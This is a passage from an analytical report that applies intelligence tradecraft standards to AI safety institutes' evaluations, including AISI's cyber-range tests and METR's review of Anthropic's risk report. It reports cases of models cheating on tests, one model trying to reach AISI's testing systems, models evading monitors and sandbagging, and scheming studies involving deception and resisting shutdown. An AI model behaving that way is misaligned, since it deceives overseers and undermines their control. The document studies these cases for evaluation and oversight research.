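Riehle, a former counterintelligence analyst, examines three tests: accuracy, compliance with the standards, and influence on decisions. He has different objections to each.

A report can meet the standards and still be poor, and reviewers from different agencies have different grading habits even after training. Riehle also cites Josh Kerbel, who worries that the standards may become the whole definition of quality. Kerbel wants analysts to find unexpected connections in large amounts of information, which he thinks conflicts with writing to a list of rules. Other researchers concluded in 2023 that ratings based on ICD 203 are not a valid measure of rigour.

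Judging accuracy takes time, and reviewers may never learn whether a judgment was right. A good warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Riehle describes an Estonian commander, General Martin Herem, who told his intelligence chief that "failure is written into your job description". If the chief warns of war and the army mobilizes, the enemy may decide not to attack, and people will say the warning was false. The chief also fails if war comes without a warning. Riehle adds that physical facts, such as a missile's range, are much easier to check than a leader's decision.

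Influence on decisions is the hardest to measure. Riehle once wrote a report and a few days later saw an operation that fitted it closely, but he never found out whether the report had influenced it. Agencies attach feedback forms to their reports, but few readers complete them, and those who do tend to be either delighted or annoyed. A report can also have little influence for reasons unrelated to its quality. In October 1990 an American estimate correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break apart and that violence would follow, but it had little effect, partly because officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia.

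Each test can mislead if an agency uses it alone. For example, a report that tells a minister what the minister already believes might "make a difference" whether or not it is true. Riehle would use all three tests, mainly to find good examples for other analysts to copy. This is sensible for training, but only measuring accuracy can show whether the reforms made judgments more accurate.

### Are marginal gains enough?

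Some critics expected little from the reforms. Richard Betts had argued in a 1978 article that the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures usually come from the decision makers who read the reports, because they have fixed ideas about policy and too little time to think. He concluded that intelligence "can be improved marginally, but not radically, by altering the analytic system". He also thought it dangerous to believe otherwise, because officials might become too sure that reform had made threats predictable.

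Marcoci and colleagues recount how later critics applied Betts's argument to the 2004 reforms. John Gentry, for instance, sorted states' failures to use intelligence against surprise into six types. Only two concern analysis, and he held that neither explained the attacks of 2001. Betts's argument fits the Iraq estimate less well. Policy makers may have been set on war, but it was analysts who treated an assumption as a fact.

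One reply to Betts is that small improvements can be worth a lot. Mandel and Tetlock point out that agencies can justify spending millions if doing so makes a trillion-dollar mistake even slightly less likely. Lowering the chance by one in 100,000 would be worth $10 million. They use this to argue for research into what works, and it is a good argument for that. It is a weaker argument for keeping any particular rule, because the same arithmetic would justify every reform that someone hoped might help.

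Marcoci and colleagues say that ICD 203 has delivered at least the marginal improvement that Betts thought possible. Their experiments do not support this, because they tested the grading of reports, not the accuracy of the judgments in them.

The reforms may also have created the false security that Betts warned about. If they restored officials' trust without making judgments more accurate, officials would now rely more on reports that are wrong as often as before. Fingar's evidence of restored confidence cannot rule this out.

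### Which practices have evidence behind them

The table separates evidence that a practice improves judgments from evidence that it improves something else, such as readers' understanding.

| Practice | Required by ICD 203? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | No, though agencies teach it | Against: no gain in accuracy, and less coherent probabilities |
| Standard likelihood terms | Yes | Slightly less accurate than exact percentages; nobody has compared them with free wording |
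| Printing the range beside the term | No | For: readers understand the forecast much better |
| Confidence levels | Yes | Effect on accuracy untested |
| Describing sources, stating assumptions, weighing alternatives, explaining changes | Yes | Effect on accuracy untested |
| Grading reports against the standards | Yes | Averaged grades can be reliable; the only studies said to link them to accuracy are not public |
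| Ombudsman | Yes | Exposed political pressure in 2020; effect on accuracy untested |
| Training in probability, and forecasting in teams | No | For: better scores in the tournaments |
| Averaging several people's estimates | No | For: smaller errors in experiments |
| Scoring forecasts and correcting for known bias | No | For: better calibration in Canada and in the tournaments |

It is unknown whether the reforms made American intelligence more accurate. No published study has tested whether the main tradecraft standards improve accuracy. The ODNI does not require most of the practices with the best evidence of improving accuracy.

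A rule whose effect on accuracy is untested can still be worth keeping for another purpose. Describing sources, for example, lets an official see that a claim rests on one doubtful informant, which is valuable even if the analyst's probability stays the same. But an agency that adopts the rule to improve its forecasts has no evidence that the rule will do so.

The ODNI could learn a good deal from its old reports without running a new experiment. It has graded reports since 2006, and the dates covered by most forecasts in the older ones have passed. Its staff could draw a few hundred of these reports, have readers who have not seen the grades turn the forecasts into probabilities, and score them for accuracy. If high-graded reports were no more accurate than low-graded ones on questions of similar difficulty, the ODNI would know that its grades do not measure good judgment.

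## How AI institutes state their findings now

British analysts have already applied intelligence standards to AI. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dated May 2025, comes from the assessment staff of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency. These staff, who belong to the same profession as other British intelligence analysts, print the Probability Yardstick near the top and state their judgments in the yardstick's terms, as NCSC analysts did in a January 2024 assessment.

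The yardstick lets a reader turn their likelihood terms into numbers. The analysts called fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027", which means a chance of about 25 to 35 per cent. But in the next sentence they wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", with no likelihood term. If full automation has a 30 per cent chance, there is also a 30 per cent chance that skilled attackers won't need to stay involved, and an official who remembered only the second sentence would miss that risk.

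The forecast is also hard to score. "To 2027" could mean until that year begins or until it ends, and the analysts did not define "advanced". By May 2026 AISI had seen two models complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, and in December it reported that newer models had beaten its hardest simulated network. Without clearer definitions, readers can't tell whether such results count against "unlikely".

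Five of the seven likelihood terms in the six key judgments are "almost certainly", which is easy to say about a broad event. The analysts judged that AI will almost certainly continue to make "elements of" hacking operations more effective. That would be true even if AI only helped criminals write better scam emails, so the event is vague even though the yardstick makes its likelihood precise.

The NCSC analysts also gave no confidence ratings. They said they combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, but didn't say which sources support which judgments. For example, they wrote that attackers are "almost certainly already using AI" for tasks such as researching victims, but a reader couldn't tell whether this judgment came from intercepted messages or security companies' reports.

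### Four official documents compared

The AI institutes write a different kind of document. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public account of what it had learned from testing more than 30 models since November 2023. AISI warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and according to the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it was not intended to make policy recommendations either.

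Each CAISI evaluation covers one model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Both models are Chinese and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The table puts the same questions to all four documents.

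| | AISI, trends | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | NCSC, cyber threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties likelihood words to numbers? | No; uses "likely" and "unlikely" | No; hardly uses such words | No; uses "probably" | Yes, the British yardstick |
| States confidence and its basis? | No levels; gives standard errors and a list of limitations | No levels; gives 95% intervals and the method | No levels; gives 95% intervals and the method | No levels; lists types of source in general terms |
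| Separates results from judgments? | Partly | Partly | Yes, in labelled rows | No; prints judgments without the evidence |
| Weighs other explanations? | Yes, for several findings | Checks for errors in its own set-up | Checks for errors in its own set-up | No |
| Explains changes from earlier judgments? | First edition | No | No | Names the 2024 assessment but not what changed |
| Records dissent? | No | Reports the developer's rival results | Reports the developer's rival claims and answers them | No |

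The NCSC analysts gave their judgments numerical meanings but published none of the evidence. AISI and CAISI published a great deal of numerical evidence, but used undefined words for the conclusions an official would care about most.

AISI tested self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, with 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model's success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent in summer 2025. AISI wrote that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". That judgment matters more than the percentages, but "unlikely" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance.

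CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It may have hedged because the model's scores were close to those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model in CAISI's earlier tests. CAISI gives scores for both models on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GLM-5.2 is ahead on six and behind on two, but seven of the eight gaps are about two points or less. The exception is a seven-point lead on a hacking benchmark, where CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. "Probably" seems fair given this evidence, but a reader can't tell whether CAISI meant 60 per cent or 90 per cent, or whether its doubt was about the scores, the choice of benchmarks or some open-weight model it had not tested.

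Numbers can be unclear too. AISI found that people without expertise who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The text doesn't give the internet group's success rate, so readers can't work out the AI users' rate from the odds alone. It would be about 34 per cent if the internet group's rate was 10 per cent, and about 76 per cent if that rate was 40 per cent. AISI also used "apprentice" in two ways. In the summary, "apprentice-level" hacking tasks need less than a year of experience, but in the glossary an apprentice has one to three years.

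CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has the best layout of the four. Each main topic opens with a small table that has separate rows for CAISI's overall assessment, its own results and the developer's claims. The developer, Z.ai, placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. In the same row, CAISI responded that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark CAISI had built. This layout is very close to ICD 203's requirement that analysts separate information from judgments, and the ODNI could borrow it.

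AISI was the most careful about rival explanations. Its staff searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) and found no model reasoning about it, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that models might still be sandbagging in ways its monitors could not detect. It also gave two possible reasons why the gap between open and closed models appeared to be four months on one measure and eight on another: developers of open models may train harder for popular benchmarks, or their models may struggle more with long tasks.

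None of the four documents records a disagreement among its authors. The International AI Safety Report does note disagreements among researchers, which suits a review of published research. Staff at a testing institute are more likely to disagree about their own work, such as whether a test resembles a real attack, and outsiders don't hear about those disagreements.

### What repeated tests add

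The institutes have some advantages over intelligence analysts. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at every task, whereas analysts cannot make Norland prepare the same missile ten times to see how often it launches.

AISI uses those attempts to calculate a standard error, which shows roughly how far the average score might be off by chance. It divides the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model always solves 10 of 20 tasks and always fails the other 10, its average is 50 per cent and its standard error is about 11 percentage points.

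AISI does this because it wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, and 20 tasks is a small sample for that, even though the model would score exactly 50 per cent again on the same tasks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, argues in its guidance document AI 800-3 that evaluations become more statistically valid when evaluators make this kind of choice explicitly, by choosing a statistical model for analysing their results. AISI's choice also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 20 tasks were really four versions each of five problems, the standard error should be about twice as large.

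CAISI combined results from different benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method treats each AI model as a student with ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities that best fitted the results and converted them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.

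On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 28, and the American model GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, plus or minus 46. CAISI called the scores similar. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an analyst could also put the chance that DeepSeek's model has the higher true score at about 97 per cent, or "almost certain" on the ICD 203 scale. The advantage would still be small, since on a task that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 57 per cent of the time.

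Institutes can also guard against cherry-picking evidence. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, its model performed about as well as American models released some two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them had never been public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained its model on them. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly, and then published enough of its method for others to criticize.

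NIST is extending its guidance to experiments with people. Its draft on measuring uplift, the extra help that AI gives a person attempting something dangerous, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### What the error bars leave out

A standard error covers only chance variation within one way of running a test. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks for GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, while the reported margins of error were only about one point. AISI refined the software and instructions around a leading model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026 it also found that letting models use more computing power changes how capable they appear and how fast the field seems to be moving. AISI therefore warns that it may underestimate what models can do.

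A model can also get a good score by cheating. To measure how often models did this on its hacking tests, AISI built an automated monitor, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand. AISI asks readers to treat the resulting figures as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. In one test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

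Repetition doesn't remove errors like these, because every run shares them, just as ten reports from one lying informant would share the same lie.

The largest gap is between passing a test and causing harm. A criminal has to want to use the model, get past its safeguards, and act against people who defend themselves. AISI's standard errors don't measure any of this, and AISI states that success on its simplified self-replication tasks does not guarantee success in a real setting. Estimating the danger requires assumptions about attackers and defenders that the institutes' published statistics don't cover, much as an intelligence analyst has to make assumptions about Norland's generals.

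### Changed findings and the monitoring report

AI findings go out of date quickly, so the ICD 203 standard on explaining changes matters more to an institute than to most analysts. AISI explains changes between publications fairly well. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It also reported in July that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

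These lags are easy to misread. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while AISI's range of four to seven months covers the same model. Both estimates could be right, because AISI measured only hacking and CAISI combined five subjects. CAISI also put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but four months behind at hacking. A minister who sees "eight months" in one briefing and "four" in the next could easily think China had halved the gap.

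Small revisions are harder to track. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July 2026 on its cover but gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so CAISI apparently edited it after the cover date without telling readers. CAISI also updated its page on DeepSeek V4 Pro a day after publishing it and did not list the changes.

AISI's work on monitoring is the best example of an institute checking its own earlier judgment. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis to assess how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. One common safeguard is a monitor, often another AI model, that reads an AI agent's actions and written reasoning and can block harmful actions. The researchers expected this kind of oversight to weaken unless someone intervened.

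AISI then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before release. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some "faster than we anticipated". According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In simulations where AISI told models to escape from a weakly secured environment, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

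Few intelligence agencies publish a forecast and then report seven months later how it compares with new measurements. But "faster than we anticipated" is useful to outsiders only if the researchers had said how fast they expected. A forecast such as "we expect the monitor to miss 20 per cent of escapes by December" would have let anyone measure the error.

### An outside review of a company's risk report

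Companies also publish judgments about risk, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine the reasoning behind one of its own. It had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October.

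METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The two organizations agreed on the likelihood but gave different reasons for it. If good safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but a judgment based on the current model's limited ability could become outdated with the next release. An intelligence analyst would call limited ability the key assumption, and ICD 203 would require the analyst to explain the implications if it proved wrong.

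METR also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose METR would conclude "low" nine times in ten if the risk were low, but also six times in ten if it were high. Someone who was already 80 per cent sure that the risk was low would be only about 86 per cent sure after reading METR's conclusion. These figures are invented, but they show why reviewers should report how often their method would miss a high risk as well as what they concluded.

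METR's statement in effect gives a likelihood with low confidence, and explains both. A number would have made it clearer, because a "low" risk of catastrophe could be 1 in 50 or 1 in 100,000, and Anthropic and METR may have meant different things by the word.

The public can't fully check the disagreement, because Anthropic's public report leaves out some examples that METR was able to read. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without an outside reviewer, readers would have had no hint of this.

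### What the public does not see

AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies before it published the trends report, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report names no models or companies, and AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse.

AISI tested the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart and reported the results without naming the models. An expert needed 10 minutes to get dangerous biological information out of one and more than seven hours for the other. A hospital or bank choosing between suppliers would want to know which was which, as would a member of parliament asking whether the companies keep their promises. Anonymity also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders cannot compare AISI's result with another test of the same model. But AISI's access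 to the models is voluntary, and anonymity may be part of the reason companies grant it.

CAISI names the models but keeps several of its tests private, including the one for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads. This is reasonable because a public test's questions can end up in the data that companies train their models on, and scores then stop measuring ability. But the public has to rely on CAISI's description of the test, much as readers of an intelligence report rely on its description of a secret informant.

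Least is known about how the US government tests American models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days early. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not release information about the framework. So outsiders can't tell what standard of evidence the government applies, whether it records disagreements among testers, or how it decides, based on test results, to ask a company to hold a model back.

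Some of this testing is probably classified. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes CAISSI as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the intelligence community and the Department of Defense. If intelligence agencies write up classified evaluations as analytic products, ICD 203 would already apply to those products, though the public could not tell how well the agencies complied.

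The same description gives CAISSI duties that an intelligence analyst could not have. CAISSI is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards, while judging how dangerous American and rival models are. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the president's staff. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage CAISSI. ICD 203 and its ombuds, which are meant to protect analysts from political pressure, do not cover CAISSI's testers.

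## One AI evaluation rewritten to the intelligence standards

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The same day, the NCSC drew a much wider conclusion in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose summary states that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Neither AISI's headline nor the NCSC's summary gives a likelihood or a confidence level. Rewriting AISI's finding to the ICD 203 standards is one way to show officials how far the test supports the warning.

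### What AISI tested

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak point for the models to find in earlier simulations, but not in this one. The models' only goal was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, and they had no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

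AISI disclosed at length several conditions that favoured the models, which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion. One group of Windows security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

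The indented sentences below are this reference's own illustration of how an analyst might write up the finding. AISI did not write them.

### Source and observation

> AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. It ran the tests itself, on a network that it built with a security firm and that the NCSC reviewed.

AISI had already published these facts, but putting them beside the finding makes it easier to see that the NCSC's warning is not a second, independent source for what happened on the network, which the NCSC helped to review. A minister who received both documents on the same day might otherwise think that two agencies had reached the same result separately.

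> GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. The passage contains no judgment about real networks. It also avoids "autonomously", which means "without human help" in this field but could suggest to a newcomer that the models attacked on their own initiative. AISI told them to attack, so the test measured their ability to attack, not their tendency to do so.

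### What twelve successes can prove

A statistical bound describes this part of the finding better than any likelihood term. If a model's true success rate on the network is *p*, the chance that it succeeds in all of *n* independent runs is *pⁿ*. The lowest success rate that gives at least a 5 per cent chance of this result is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, known as the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound.

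| Result | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 78% |
| 11 of 11 (GPT-6 Astra) | 76% |
| 11 of 12 (GPT-6 Astra, if the unfinished run had failed) | 66% |
| 59 of 59 (hypothetical) | 95% |

The formula used earlier for the unexamined coin gives GPT-6.2 Astra a probability of (12 + 1) / (12 + 2), or 93 per cent, of succeeding in one more run, which is "very likely" on the ICD 203 scale. An analyst who read "every completed run" and wrote "almost certain" would be claiming more than 12 runs can support.

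The bound also makes it possible to estimate the cost of greater certainty. AISI would need 47 more successes, without a failure, to raise the lower bound to 95 per cent. At the median price, that is about $7,900 of model usage, which is cheap for a government. An analyst who writes "moderate confidence" has no comparable way to estimate the cost of reaching "high".

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make it very unlikely that the gap between the model generations is due to chance. Just three failures in a row would put the upper bound on a model's success rate at 63 per cent, which is below the lower bound for both newer models.

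All of these figures come from one network, so AISI has a sample of one for estimating how often the models would beat other networks. The same formula with *n* = 1 gives a lower bound of 5 per cent, and even that holds only if Zero Energy was picked at random from the networks an official cares about.

### From the test to real networks

The differences between Zero Energy and a real company's network do not all point the same way.

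| Difference from a real network | Probable effect on the models' task |
|---|---|
| Nobody responded to intrusions | Easier |
| Some Windows protections were off | Easier |
| The latest software updates were missing | Easier than at a firm that updates promptly |
| A setup error gave extra access | Easier |
| There were no neglected old systems and no real users | Harder |
| No human guided the models | Harder |
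| There were no cloud services | Unclear |

AISI noted that a network without cloud services is unusual today. This weakens the support for the NCSC's phrase "all organisations" if its warning rests on this test alone, though the NCSC also sees real attacks.

> We infer that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over real company networks of similar strength. This assumes that the setup error and the missing protections did not determine the result. If they did, we can conclude little from the test about well-protected networks. We also assume that an attacker can get the model to cooperate. If not, the danger comes from stolen or unprotected models, not from the public version.

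Some evidence on the second assumption comes from OpenAI, which reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate doesn't translate into a rate of failed attacks. A criminal can keep trying until a request gets through, but an attack that lasts 15 hours needs the model to keep cooperating, and OpenAI also monitors accounts.

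Reports of real attacks support the inference less than they first appear to. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Zero Energy tested whether a leading model could work out a new route into a well-protected network. The reported attacks are fast, cheap versions of familiar ones, so they are not evidence that a model can do this.

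OpenAI's own safety rating depends on the same inference from test results to real-world ability. One way a model can qualify as "Critical" is by being able to carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models, which is right if Zero Energy counts as hardened. The security company Irregular also tested the earlier model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may disagree more about what counts as "hardened" than about what the model can do.

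### Other explanations

AISI researchers have themselves warned against skipping this step. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim could use language, but when he reviewed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Most researchers had not tested the more mundane explanation that the animal signed more or less at random until someone fed him.

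Summerfield and colleagues found four similar faults in the scheming studies: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and exaggerated interpretation. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. However, the researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of sandbagging, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, which is consistent with models simply following instructions. The critics suggest recasting conflicts such as those over a shutdown command as harmless stories, for instance by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model also wavers over dessert, its wavering over shutdown is less sinister.

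Some of the researchers they criticized had anticipated the complaint. These researchers described their study, in which a model made an insider trade and then hid it from its manager, as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen. Another researcher, who helped start this line of work, welcomed the critique and agreed that later studies should be more rigorous, but took it to mean that the early work was preliminary rather than bad. Apollo Research, whose studies the critics discuss, has since run a more controlled experiment. When its researchers removed a model's written thoughts about being tested, the rate of scheming rose from 13 to 24 per cent, and when they inserted such thoughts, it fell by a quarter.

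The existence-proof defence works when the question is whether something can happen at all. It does not show how often it will happen, which is usually what a government wants to know. It also depends on the thing observed really being the thing claimed, so the experimenter still has to rule out more ordinary explanations.

By these tests the Zero Energy finding does well. AISI counted successes instead of describing one impressive run, and GPT-5.6 Sol served as a control. Several other explanations remain:

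> The setup error may have made the network easy to enter. We think the error alone is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. But the Astra models may have needed the error as well as their greater skill. The missing protections and updates may have mattered in the same way. The models may also have cheated by getting the answer from outside the intended network.

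Cheating belongs on the list because AISI had found it so often before. The rewritten finding should therefore explain how the testers ruled it out this time.

AISI's interpretation of how the models worked also needs an alternative. Its technical report describes them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on earlier networks and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. But the earlier networks contained a planted weak point, so a model had less need to do research there. The better comparison is with what GPT-5.6 Sol attempted on Zero Energy before it failed. If Sol ran the same kind of experiments but did them badly, the new behaviour came from the harder network, and the new skill is running the experiments well.

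### The judgment

> With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra is likely (55–80 per cent) to gain administrator control of a real company network in a single attempt if the network has protections like Zero Energy's and nobody is responding to intrusions. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because the evidence is first-hand but comes from one network. The model is unlikely (20–45 per cent) to succeed if trained staff are watching the same network and responding. We have low confidence in this judgment, because AISI did not test the model against defenders.

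The two likelihoods come from a calculation that uses one number from AISI and two assumptions. The model has about a 93 per cent chance of beating Zero Energy again. If 80 per cent of such successes would still occur after AISI corrected the setup error and restored the protections, the likelihood is 0.93 × 0.8, or 74 per cent. If the model would also escape alert defenders half the time, the likelihood falls to 37 per cent.

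The 80 per cent and the 50 per cent are guesses. The closest data on defenders come from Irregular's evasion tasks, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51. These were small, separate exercises with the earlier Astra model, so they can't settle the chance of escaping defenders. Another analyst could reasonably put that chance at 20 per cent, which would cut the final figure from 37 to 15 per cent. Replacing 93 with the statistical lower bound of 78 would only cut it to 31. Most of the uncertainty about real networks therefore comes from the steps that AISI did not measure, and another hundred runs on Zero Energy would not reduce that uncertainty.

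In ICD 203, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, which is a reason for an institute to publish more than what it measured, even if it might prefer not to. The rewritten estimate could well be wrong, but readers who disagree with the 50 per cent can substitute their own figure and see what follows, which they cannot do with "changes the risk calculus".

> We would lower our estimate for undefended networks if the model won fewer than half of 12 runs after AISI corrected the setup error and restored the missing protections. We would raise our estimate for defended networks if the model won most of its runs against a trained team. We would raise both if investigators found that attackers had used a model to enter a well-protected network through a previously unknown weakness.

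AISI could run two of these checks itself. The check on real attacks depends on the NCSC and needs a precise definition before anyone starts counting. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts in early November had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws that companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements may be about different things, but an official following the trend would struggle to tell.

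### Which standards helped

Three standards added information. Separating observation from judgment added the most, because it showed that no published argument supported the step from one network to "all organisations". Analysing alternatives produced a list of tests worth running, including a corrected version of the original test. Describing the source showed that the NCSC's warning was not independent of AISI's test.

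The uncertainty standard had mixed results. Stating a likelihood made the guesses explicit. The confidence labels "moderate" and "low" added no information beyond the "because" clauses. For the test itself, the statistical bound was more exact than either the likelihood scale or the confidence scale.

The standards on clear argument and on explaining changes also added length but little substance, because AISI had already met them. It put its main result first and compared it with the result from April, when a model first completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The evaluation lacked only a forecast to compare with the result. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", but did not say how long.

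Customer relevance hardly applied to AISI's report, since advising organisations on what to do is the NCSC's job. The standard on visuals did not apply, because a result of 12 successes in 12 runs does not need a chart. The rewritten judgment is clear enough for someone to check its accuracy, but a high mark for clarity would not show that it is accurate. Testing it would require a real network, its owner's permission and a team of defenders.

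## Arguments for and against adoption

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed that AI institutes adopt ICD 203. Several people want to borrow other parts of intelligence work, mainly its warning systems, formal estimates and centres for pooling information. The arguments below about the tradecraft standards are therefore this report's own inferences, except where a source is cited.

### Proposals to borrow from intelligence

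The most detailed proposal concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer stop or reverse what an AI system does. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes tracking this risk with "indications and warning", a method American agencies developed early in the Cold War. Analysts list indicators, the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving missiles. They then look for indications, evidence that any of these steps is happening. The seven indicators for AI include deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. A warning scale runs from Level 0 (normal) to Level 5 (emergency).

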